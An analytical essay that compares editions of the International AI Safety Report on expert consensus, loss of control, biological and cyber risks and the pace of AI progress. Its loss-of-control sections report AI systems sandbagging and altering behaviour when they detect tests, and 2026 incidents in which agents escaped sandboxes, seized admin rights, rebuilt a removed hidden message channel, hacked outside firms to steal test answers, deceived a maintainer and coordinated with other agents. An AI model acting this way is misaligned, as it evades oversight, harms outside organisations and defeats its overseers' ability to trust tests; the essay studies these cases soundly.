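
In this series, "consensus" could mean agreement within at least three groups: the people who worked on a report, the Panel members nominated by governments, and the research field. The 2024 procedures use the word for the last two. Under them, the reports should state the field's consensus, and Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the Panel's members.

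Most of the consensus claims in the first two editions are about the field, with phrases such as "among researchers" or "scientific consensus". Their basis is often hard to trace. The Interim Report gives no reference for its claim that, by "general consensus", AI falls short of human-level reasoning, or for the introduction's claim about rapid progress. The writers cite hundreds of studies of what AI does, but those studies don't measure what experts believe. The unreferenced claims rest on the writers' own knowledge of their colleagues, checked by reviewers who know many of the same people. That is probably good enough for an uncontroversial point, but less so for one on which experts are closely divided.

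The agreement that each edition records depends partly on who took part. Bengio took no input from private companies for the Interim Report, to avoid conflicts of interest, although he acknowledged that they had driven most recent advances and did research that the report cites (marked with an asterisk in the reference list). *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from the think tank IAPS, credits the UK-led project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but describes it as designed with a narrow scope and a "limited set of stakeholders". The later editions addressed part of that criticism by adding company reviewers and more civil society groups. The "experts" of 2024 and 2026 are therefore not quite the same group, so their views as a group could differ even if no individual changed their mind.

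In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe a "high degree of convergence" among the contributors, but it is unclear who belongs to that group. In the introduction, they count over 100 experts in the writing team, including the Panel. On their page about process, they give the team just over 30 members and treat the Panel as reviewers. They describe no poll of either group. The convergence is best read as the judgement of the Chair and lead writers after they had seen the comments.

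Panel membership cannot be taken as a government's agreement with the report. Even in 2024, the 31 Panel members who left no note had a chance to object and did not, but they signed no statement of support. One member may also convey the views of several people. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that he acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, and he named Leavy and two other professors.

### Open splits and unnamed experts

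In his foreword to the Interim Report, Bengio argued for reporting disagreement because examining experts' differences prepares the way for informed policy and encourages research that could settle them. The UK government likewise presented marking "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" as a form of transparency. The fairness dispute supports their case, since a policymaker who knows that the disagreement is about practice rather than theory knows which studies to ask for.

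A note of dissent can also protect the main text, because people who can only object by changing a sentence will press for a weaker one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends letting an advisory council add footnotes of dissenting opinion to the UN panel's annual report. To encourage political support, the council could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change. The AI Safety Report's Panel had the dissenting footnote but no vote on amendments.

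Most of the disagreement in the series is nevertheless anonymous, which limits its use. Suppose 90 of 100 experts think a risk is decades away and ten expect it within a few years. An edition could accurately report that "some experts" expect the risk soon and "others" think it is decades away, and the same sentence would still be true if the numbers reversed over the following year. A reader comparing the two editions would not see that the majority view had collapsed. The wording also gives equal weight to a view held by a handful of people and one held by nearly everyone, which can make a fringe position look respectable or a mainstream one look shaky.

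The reports sometimes indicate roughly what proportion of experts hold a view. "Most experts agree" and "many economists expect" convey more than "some", although no edition appears to define "many". In the full text of the Interim Report's fairness section, each side of the argument has its own citations, so a reader can find out who holds which view. The executive summaries have no citations, so a reader can't tell from them who "some experts" are.

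The vagueness can reasonably be defended. Exact shares would require a survey, and the result would depend heavily on who counted as an expert and how the questions were worded. A precise figure from a poor sample could mislead readers more than the word "some". For the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues also commissioned or drew on numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. These describe a range of possible futures in more definite terms than "some experts" could, but they do not show how many people believe in each one.

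## Loss of control

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both claim a consensus that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. The 2026 Report keeps the substance of this view but no longer mentions a consensus. Five months after its publication, AI companies began to disclose that models under test had entered the real systems of outside organisations, so readers can also compare the view with later events.

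The worry about losing control of AI is nearly as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The International AI Safety Reports describe agreement among experts about present systems and deep disagreement about future ones. These two claims are easy to confuse because they appear side by side in the summaries.

### The wording in each edition

| | What loss of control means | Present systems | Future systems |
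|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they clearly cause harm | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe |
| 2025 Report | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Over the next several years: implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe |
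| First Key Update | No definition | No overall verdict | No positions given |
| 2026 Report | Summary: as in 2025. Chapter: regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | They "lack the capabilities" but are improving | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |

The reports' discussion of loss of control narrowed after the first edition. The Interim Report included social causes, such as economic pressure to hand decisions over to AI. The 2025 Report called this kind "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system because they trust it, or because its decisions are too fast or too complex to check. In "active" loss of control, the system itself behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The 2025 and 2026 chapters are mostly about the active kind.

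The 2026 chapter also has a new threshold, although the summary keeps the old one. Bengio and colleagues now require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which is usually stricter than requiring that there be no clear path to regaining it. If engineers spend a week not knowing how to regain control and then find a cheap fix, the case meets the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold is looser in one respect, because it also covers cases in which everyone knows how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly, for example because it would mean shutting down much of a country's computing.

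### Present systems

The 2025 Report's summary repeats the Interim Report's sentence about present systems word for word, but the chapters differ slightly. In 2024, the Interim Report described "broad agreement among AI experts" that known systems posed no significant risk of this kind, and added that the risk appeared negligible. The 2025 Report first stated as fact that existing systems could not undermine human control, then said that experts agreed. The statement of fact was therefore already in the 2025 Report, and the 2026 Report only dropped the sentence about experts.

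The word "consensus" appears nowhere in the 2026 summary, and Bengio and colleagues mention no expert who thought that the systems of early 2026 could cause a loss of control. The word's absence is therefore not a sign that the consensus had broken. It doesn't show greater confidence either, because the summary replaced a statement about expert agreement with one about what AI can do, and the test drawn from the climate assessments can't be used to compare the two.

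The second half of the 2026 sentence warns that systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The 2025 summary already mentions "modest further advancements" towards the capabilities that a loss of control would probably require, but in a separate paragraph from its reassurance. The 2026 summary puts the warning and the reassurance in one sentence.

The more important change is that AI systems were much more capable in 2026 than in 2024. The margin of safety may have shrunk even though the verdict stayed the same. No edition measures that margin, or could easily have done so, since both full reports acknowledge that experts do not know, or do not agree on, which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control.

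Both reports list capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. The 2025 chapter has a table of ten, including deception, long-term planning, persuasion and the ability of a system to copy itself. The 2026 table lists seven and is labelled non-exhaustive. It leaves out general research, the development of other AI systems and offensive cyber skills, although the text mentions cyber skills as a way for a system to resist people who try to regain control. Leaving cyber skills out of the table looks unfortunate in hindsight, since models in the 2026 incidents hacked into other organisations.

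### The next several years

The Interim Report already recorded a split among experts over future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It said the dispute was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood, and that expert opinion could not replace the missing research.

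The 2025 Report has the same three positions, but it changes "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood", and its summary limits the question to "the next several years". The series defines neither "low" nor "modest", and the 2025 Report gives no reason for the change, so the new wording may only be a better description of what people in the middle already thought. If the words had defined meanings, the change would show a clear rise in concern, because the earlier wording had no time limit and an event cannot be more probable within a few years than over an unlimited period.

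The 2025 report also makes a conditional forecast. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, systems gaining the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years cannot be ruled out, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. The forecast is more useful than the three positions because it shows policymakers that they should watch the pace of progress. It also explains part of the disagreement, since two experts could accept the forecast and still differ about loss of control because they expect progress at different speeds.

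In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reduced the three positions to two. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, and others view them as likely enough to merit attention, given how severe they could be. There is no longer a separate position for experts who simply think loss of control is likely, so someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 80% now fall into the same group, although they would probably want very different policies. The chapter also drops the time limit and the conditional forecast, and states only that the timeline remains uncertain.

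The International AI Safety Report 2026 traces the dispute over loss of control to three sources: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. The 2025 chapter listed only the first two as main factors. Adding deployment is sensible, because a system with access to cloud computing and permission to run programs can do damage that a customer service chatbot cannot.

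The chapter also cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the opposing view. The sceptics' reasons, as the editions present them, have changed since 2024. In the Interim Report, they argued that researchers had made little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared. In the 2026 Report, they argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Real incidents can provide evidence for or against the claim about monitoring.

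### From mathematics to laboratory experiments

Part of the early case for concern was a mathematical argument about systems that have a goal and can plan well. An overseer who can switch off such a system could prevent it from reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. For most possible goals, the best plan therefore includes avoiding interference. The 2025 chapter gives the example of a machine whose only purpose is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once someone has turned it off.

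Bengio and the other writers also said that the main weakness of these results is that some of the key models, for simplicity, wrongly treat every way a system might generalise from its training as equally likely. Developers have a good deal of influence over what a system learns to pursue. It is also unclear whether today's AI has "goals" in the sense that the mathematics requires. The 2026 chapter leaves out this mathematical work and relies mostly on experiments.

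The experiments in the earlier editions support modest conclusions. One study in the 2025 chapter examined a system that learned to summarise texts from the ratings of people working under time pressure. Its summaries became more convincing but increasingly false, and the raters mistook invented quotations for real ones. The study shows how training can reward deception that nobody wanted, but it does not show that a system would resist its overseers. Outside evaluators commissioned by OpenAI to test its o1 model before release concluded that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

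Researchers measure autonomous operation by timing how long people take to complete a set of programming and reasoning tasks, then finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The First Key Update reported that this length had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. It had doubled about every four and a half months, faster than the average of seven months since 2019 given in the 2026 Report. Bengio and colleagues still judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible", because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

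The evidence on self-copying was mixed. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but their results varied on other steps needed for self-copying. In a separate laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own program files to a new server when it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues saw a large gap between such demonstrations and a system that people could not shut down.

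### Models that recognise tests

The evidence changed most on whether models can tell a test from real use. Developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may be a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. The 2025 and 2026 Reports define this ability only by a system's behaviour and outputs, without assuming that the system is conscious.

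The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that sufficiently capable AI could in principle learn to behave well only when observed, like a dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is at home. It added that the available evidence shed little light on how likely this was. The First Key Update, published that October, had a section on the subject. It cited "preliminary research" showing that under certain circumstances systems could detect a test and alter their behaviour. It stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratories, and cited other research that found these abilities too crude to cause harm in real use.

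Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". They drew on work by outside evaluators and on developers' own pre-release tests. Their main example is a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In one test, o3 answered questions about dangerous subjects after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. In another, the evaluators gave it tasks that made no sense to see whether it would falsely report them as complete. In both cases, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

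The chapter also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. The chapter gives no rates for any of these behaviours, so "regularly" could mean a tenth of the time or nearly always.

Even so, this is the chapter's clearest case of wording that became firmer as the evidence grew. The claim stayed roughly the same over 13 months, and all three statements concern what researchers have observed, but the description changed from a theoretical possibility to a preliminary finding to a regular occurrence. The evidence also weakens the reassurance about present systems, because the judgement that current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control rests largely on tests, and the 2026 summary warns in the next sentence that tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

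### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which sees deliberately slowing AI development as the way to avoid more such cases. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had removed their guardrails and put them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In one test, instead of solving the problem, the models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, although nobody had instructed them to. They also entered other companies' systems, and OpenAI did not notice for several days.

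The trouble had begun earlier, according to a talk that OpenAI researchers gave on 5 August, which the Center for AI Safety summarised in its next newsletter. Since May, agents in separate tests had been leaving one another messages and helping with one another's tasks. This seems to have started when researchers forgot to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask other models for it. On 4 July a change the agents made caused a service outage, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights inside the company. It revoked the rights, fixed the weakness, removed the agents' message system and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Records of the agents' reasoning suggest that some agents had identified their actions as outside the scope of the test and continued anyway.

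OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed-off environments and entered three organisations' systems, as early as April. One model had also tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

Meta also found that its models had broken into companies. Another case arose at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The model also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and followed them. The institute noticed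 unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Investigators found no harm. The institute said it had never before seen deception this severe that was unprompted and directed at a real person outside a laboratory.

A milder case became public in September. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that researchers had found 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that used the board to communicate during a web search task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

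### Whether anyone lost control

These incidents do not seem to meet the report's own definition of loss of control. OpenAI and the UK institute stopped the agents once they noticed them, the damage was limited, and nothing suggests that regaining control was extremely costly, let alone impossible. The 2026 chapter distinguishes loss of control from cases in which AI merely behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had removed the guardrails to measure hacking skills, and the UK institute had switched off the models' safety filters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they meant to stay outside human control permanently.

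The dates also support this reading. Anthropic's earliest known case is from April 2026, two months after the report came out. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved models newer than those the report covered, so it does not show that the report's February statement about "current systems" was wrong.

It can also be argued that OpenAI did lose control, in the everyday sense, because its agents were on the internet without its knowledge. Hugging Face, an outsider, was the first to announce the attack, and the cooperation among the agents had gone unnoticed since May. The "clear path" to regaining control was also less clear than it looked, since OpenAI believed on 4 July that it had solved the problem, but within days the agents were back with a new message system and went further than before. If people can regain control only after they notice they have lost it, a definition based on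 how hard recovery is may miss the most dangerous period, before anyone has noticed.

These facts also weaken, but don't refute, the sceptics' argument that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Monitoring worked within about an hour at the UK institute, but at OpenAI the first intrusion came to light only because of an outage, and the fix did not prevent the second.

Several statements near the 2026 sentence have held up less well than the sentence itself. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour "in specific laboratory settings", and that models which showed it typically failed in basic ways or were detected. They also judged that current systems could not combine several such abilities in sequence in real environments. In July, the agents escaped a sandbox, coordinated with one another, entered internal networks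 and attacked an outside company, which is at least a partial combination of that kind.

Bengio himself has come close to the second reading. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he described "uncontrolled AI agents" that had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He called the behaviour well documented and the dangers "real and imminent". This sounds like a reversal, within eight months, of the flat statement in February that current systems lack the capabilities.

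The two statements are compatible because "uncontrolled" in the speech describes what the agents did for a limited time, while the 2026 definition covers only a loss of control that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only at enormous cost. Bengio listed loss of control, catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power as three global threats that call for international cooperation. He did not claim that loss of control had already happened, and he described the future as "uncertain and debated".

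Bengio was also speaking for himself. The speech calls for licensing of the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance, and the reports' mandate excludes such policy advice. He was already worried before the July disclosures. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, the abstract of a talk for a 2026 machine learning conference, he had warned that AIs in some circumstances "try to escape our control". His personal view was thus more alarmed than the text he chaired, and the speech is poor evidence of what a new edition, written and reviewed by many people, would contain.

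A new edition could still state that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but the claim would need more support than it had in February. The edition would have to specify how long a system can be outside its developer's control, and how much recovery may cost, before the definition applies. The incidents provide some of the measurements: about an hour at the UK institute, and several days at OpenAI after a first repair had failed.

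## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The reports' wording on biological weapons and cyberattacks became much stronger between 2024 and 2026, while their assessment of loss of control changed little. The 2024 Interim Report found no strong evidence that AI helped people obtain biological weapons and no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. By 2026, several companies had added safeguards because of the biological risk, and criminals were using AI in cyberattacks.

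The two changes have different causes. In cybersecurity, researchers saw AI do things it could not do before, and companies caught attackers using it. In biology, companies could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice develop biological weapons, which is a weaker finding.

| | Biological weapons | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
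| Interim Report | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose the risk | No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | No substantial evidence of a shift towards attackers |
| 2025 Report | A model "sometimes" planned better than experts with internet access | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | "Remains unclear" |
| First Key Update | Evidence "limited and contested" | Weak at full attacks without human guidance | "Currently unclear" |
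| 2026 Report | Developers "could not exclude" help to novices | More parts automated, but no full attack reported | "Remains uncertain" |

### The wording on biological weapons

Much of the argument is about uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person compared with having only the internet. In May 2024 there were few studies of uplift, and none had tested whether AI helped malicious actors with practical laboratory work. The Interim Report therefore stated that there was "no strong evidence" of a present risk, but added that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. Its chapter goes slightly further than its summary, stating that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", which is a claim about the threat itself as well as the evidence. The report did not assess chemical weapons because there was too little research, so the record on those begins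 in 2025.

The 2025 Report included a new result from OpenAI, which had compared plans for producing biological weapons written by its o1 model with plans written by people with relevant PhDs. Evaluators rated o1's plans higher 72% of the time. Earlier models had offered no significant improvement over plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium". It did not test whether o1 helped novices.

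The edition states this result three times, at different strengths. The summary says the model "sometimes performed better" than experts, which understates the 72% figure. The key information at the start of the chapter says without qualification that AI instructions "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD". Only the body of the chapter gives the figure. All three versions are based on ratings of written plans, and Bengio and the other writers warned that a novice with a good plan might still fail, because the work takes expertise, materials and practical skill.

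The First Key Update has a similar mismatch within one chapter. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" but called the evidence limited and contested, partly because many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. In the chapter's key information, they were firmer and described AI as already "uplifting both biological and cyber threats".

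The most striking sentence on biology in the 2026 summary reports a decision by companies, which released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence itself is assessed in the chapter, where Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". The Interim Report had used the same word 21 months earlier. Someone who compares only the summaries will see growing alarm, but the assessment of the evidence on uplift did not change.

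Most of the earlier studies had found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. By 2026 the evidence also included a study, published by Anthropic, in which AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues wrote that larger studies were needed to confirm such results.

Expert agreement changed less than the evidence did. In 2024, experts disagreed about how much AI could help with practical laboratory problems. In 2026, some experts argued that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still held novices back, while others argued that AI made weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone did. These two views are compatible. No edition estimates how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, so readers can't tell from the reports whether that likelihood changed.

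### Finding a risk and failing to rule it out

"There is no strong evidence of this risk" and "nobody can exclude this risk" can both be true of the same data. The first wording puts the burden of proof on people who believe in the risk, while the second puts it on people who believe a model is safe.

A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), is a good example. The researchers assigned 77 novices to work with AI and 76 to work with only the internet, then measured how many completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded, and five in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was:

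(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio above 1 would mean that the AI group did better. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The whole interval would have to be above 1 to provide significant evidence that AI helped. It would have to be below 2 to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, which a government might consider dangerous. A writer could therefore correctly report either that the trial found no significant evidence that AI helped or that it did not rule out a doubling.

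Companies took the second approach in 2025 because their safety policies call for it. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because, although it could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold for them, it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind acted because its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early warning level the company had set for technical knowledge.

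"Could not exclude" is a flawed description of risk because a bad test cannot exclude anything. A company that tests less or adopts a stricter policy may have more risks it cannot exclude, even if its models have not changed.

Still, it is informative when developers can no longer rule out a risk. The easiest way to rule one out is to show that a model fails basic tests of relevant knowledge. By 2026 the best models matched or beat experts on many of those tests, and one had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. High scores do not prove that a model would help someone in a real laboratory, but developers of these models could no longer cite low scores as evidence that it would not. The stronger wording in the 2026 report therefore reflects both a real gain in capability and a change in which question the summary addresses.

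### What the biology studies leave open

The randomised trial also found some signs that AI helped. The AI group had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 51 of the 64 people in the AI group who stayed for the whole study succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but it narrowly missed significance when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned to the groups. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one task of five and was significant only among people who did not drop out. The trial also used AI from mid-2025, and much more capable models have come out since.

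The meaning of "novice" also varies. The 2025 Report noted that some evaluators meant members of the public, others meant people with a bachelor's degree in a particular field, and some did not define the word. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, 47 of the 57 "novices" had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. Help that is enough for them may not be enough for someone with no technical training, so "could assist novices" can describe quite different risks.

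More realistic tests are hard to run because treaties and national security laws restrict work on weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and have to judge how well success on them predicts success on the dangerous ones. Governments also classify much of the relevant evidence, so a lack of public evidence is a poor guide to whether intelligence agencies have any.

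The focus on novices can also obscure a second route to harm, in which AI helps specialists do things that nobody could do before. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues introduced both routes with the word "speculatively". By 2026 researchers had used a biological AI model to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or gives beginners new abilities. These possibilities need different tests, and a trial with novices is of little help in measuring how much AI helps experts.

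### What AI can do in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological weapons because researchers can attack a copy of real software without hurting anyone. As a result, the reports' findings on cyberattacks became more specific with each edition.

In May 2024, AI systems could complete basic exercises and narrow tasks such as hacking a highly insecure website, but failed at operations with many steps. By the 2025 Report, they could manage tasks of low and medium complexity. Many of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to reach protected data. Without guidance, the models could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. An AI system had also helped find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed the flaw. OpenAI still rated o1 as low risk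 for cyberattacks, though it had raised the model's biological rating to medium.

The 2026 chapter describes further but uneven progress. One system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but solved nothing in a professional one. AI could automate more stages of an attack, but it still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what it had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

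All the editions describe which hacking tasks AI had completed, and the tasks became harder, which is a fairly clear change in the evidence. But the reports never define the categories "sophisticated" or "medium-complexity", so a reader can't measure the size of the change.

### The 77% result

The best-known figure in the 2026 cyber findings is that one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities inserted for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It patched 61%. The organisers put these "synthetic" vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, into real software, and the competitors' AI systems tried to find and repair them. The competition covered 54 million lines of code. Bengio and colleagues first reported the result in the First Key Update.

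The 2026 summary changed this to 77% "of the vulnerabilities present in real software". That is a larger claim, since nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The body of the chapter states the result accurately, and adds that the system found some flaws the organisers had not planted. The summary also leaves out the 61% that the system repaired, a figure at least as relevant to whether defenders can keep up.

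A chart in the 2025 Report shows o1 detecting 79% of vulnerabilities in tests linked to the same competition, up from 21% for GPT-4o a few months earlier. That 79% can't be compared with the later 77% to judge progress, because it is from benchmark tests of individual models in 2024. The 77% is from the final of the competition, where the AI systems also had conventional security tools.

### Real attacks and AI's share in them

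Attackers made more use of AI as its abilities grew. The 2025 Report described them as "beginning to use" AI, with state-sponsored groups exploring it to survey their targets, and called the risks growing but limited. The 2026 Report cited "strong evidence" that criminal and state-sponsored groups were actively using AI in their operations. In November 2025, one AI developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decision points.

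Much of this evidence comes from AI and security companies. An AI developer can see how people misuse its own service, but not what they do with a model they have downloaded to their own computers. The companies' evidence is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many attackers use AI, though it is good evidence that some do.

Evidence that attackers use AI also does not show that AI has increased the harm they do. The number of attacks might rise because AI makes them cheaper, because more criminals start carrying them out, or because defenders have become better at noticing them. The 2026 chapter nevertheless includes a few statements similar to the IPCC's attribution statements. In a table of recent trends, Bengio and colleagues judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They thought its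 contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

This wording is unusually close to calibrated language for the series, and the writers briefly explain their judgements. But they do not define the probability terms, and they apply the firmest one to phishing, which was outside the chapter's scope and included only for comparison. They also had no baseline for cybercrime in 2025 without AI, whereas climate scientists can run models without human influences.

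The only numerical likelihood among the cyber findings comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. The First Key Update cites this prediction with "95-100% confidence", although under the IPCC's rules the figure would be a likelihood. The prediction is less bold than the number suggests, since even a small improvement would fulfil it. It does not appear in the 2026 chapter, so there is no later figure to compare it with.

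### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. All the editions leave open which side will benefit more, though the later ones give more detailed reasons. Attackers need only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice it.

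The 2025 chapter gives the most precise answer to whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders. Bengio and the other writers thought AI was likely to tip the balance towards attackers only if it automates tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers have access to advanced AI that some defenders lack. They gave reasons to think the second condition might already hold in places. Hospitals with small security budgets may be slow to adopt AI defences, and power grid operators have strict rules about new technology, while attackers have no such constraints. Much old software also contains flaws that nobody has used advanced AI to look for, and organisations can take weeks to install a fix after its release.

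"Unclear" is therefore a fair description of the overall balance between attackers and defenders, but it can mislead people about particular cases, since a large technology company may gain from AI while a small hospital loses. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools.

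The question is still open, even though researchers learned more about it between 2024 and 2026. The balance is the difference between two gains, and evidence that both are growing does not show which is larger.

### The cyber findings in late 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. That statement is now much less reassuring, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have since hacked into companies during tests, although no criminal directed them.

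In the other statement, Bengio and colleagues gave breaking encryption as an example of a task that needed precise numerical reasoning AI lacked. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*, add that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Breaking encryption is no longer a good example of a task AI can't do, although finding a weakness is not the same as reading someone's messages.

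Officials' warnings have also become more direct. In June, representatives of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI was about to greatly strengthen offensive hacking and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026). More than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare and named hospitals among the organisations that could soon be at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI*.

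These warnings show how seriously governments and companies now take the danger, but not whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The cryptography discoveries show why that is still hard to judge. The companies that found the weaknesses were working with the US government on a response, which gave defenders a head start. How much this helps depends on whether organisations can replace the affected systems before attackers make the same discoveries.

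## The pace of progress and the effect on jobs

The speed of AI progress partly determines how serious the risks of hacking, biological misuse and loss of control become. None of the editions reports agreement on how fast AI will improve or how it will affect jobs, and experts were still divided on both questions in 2026 despite much new evidence. The two disputes are connected, because economists' views of future wages depend partly on how much of people's work they think AI will eventually be able to do.

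### "Slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly"

The summaries of the Interim Report and the 2025 Report describe experts' disagreement about the pace of progress in the same words: experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". Neither report defines the three speeds.

Much of the dispute is about scaling, which means training AI with ever more computing power and data. The Interim Report sets out both sides. Some researchers think scaling has already brought real gains in understanding and reasoning, and that much more of it, perhaps with a few moderately new ideas, could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Sceptics think current methods lack basic parts of intelligence, such as common sense, causal reasoning and the ability to draw general ideas from limited data. They think more computing power will not supply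 these, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take many years.

The Interim Report also hints at how strongly experts held these views. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The 2025 summary leaves this out, and the 2025 chapter instead adds that "both expert opinions and available evidence" support each of the three speeds. It would have been more accurate to say that they are compatible with each speed, since evidence that supports three conflicting forecasts does not help anyone choose between them.

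In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a wider range of plausible paths, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration, with "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The low end had moved from slow progress to none, after another year in which AI improved quickly.

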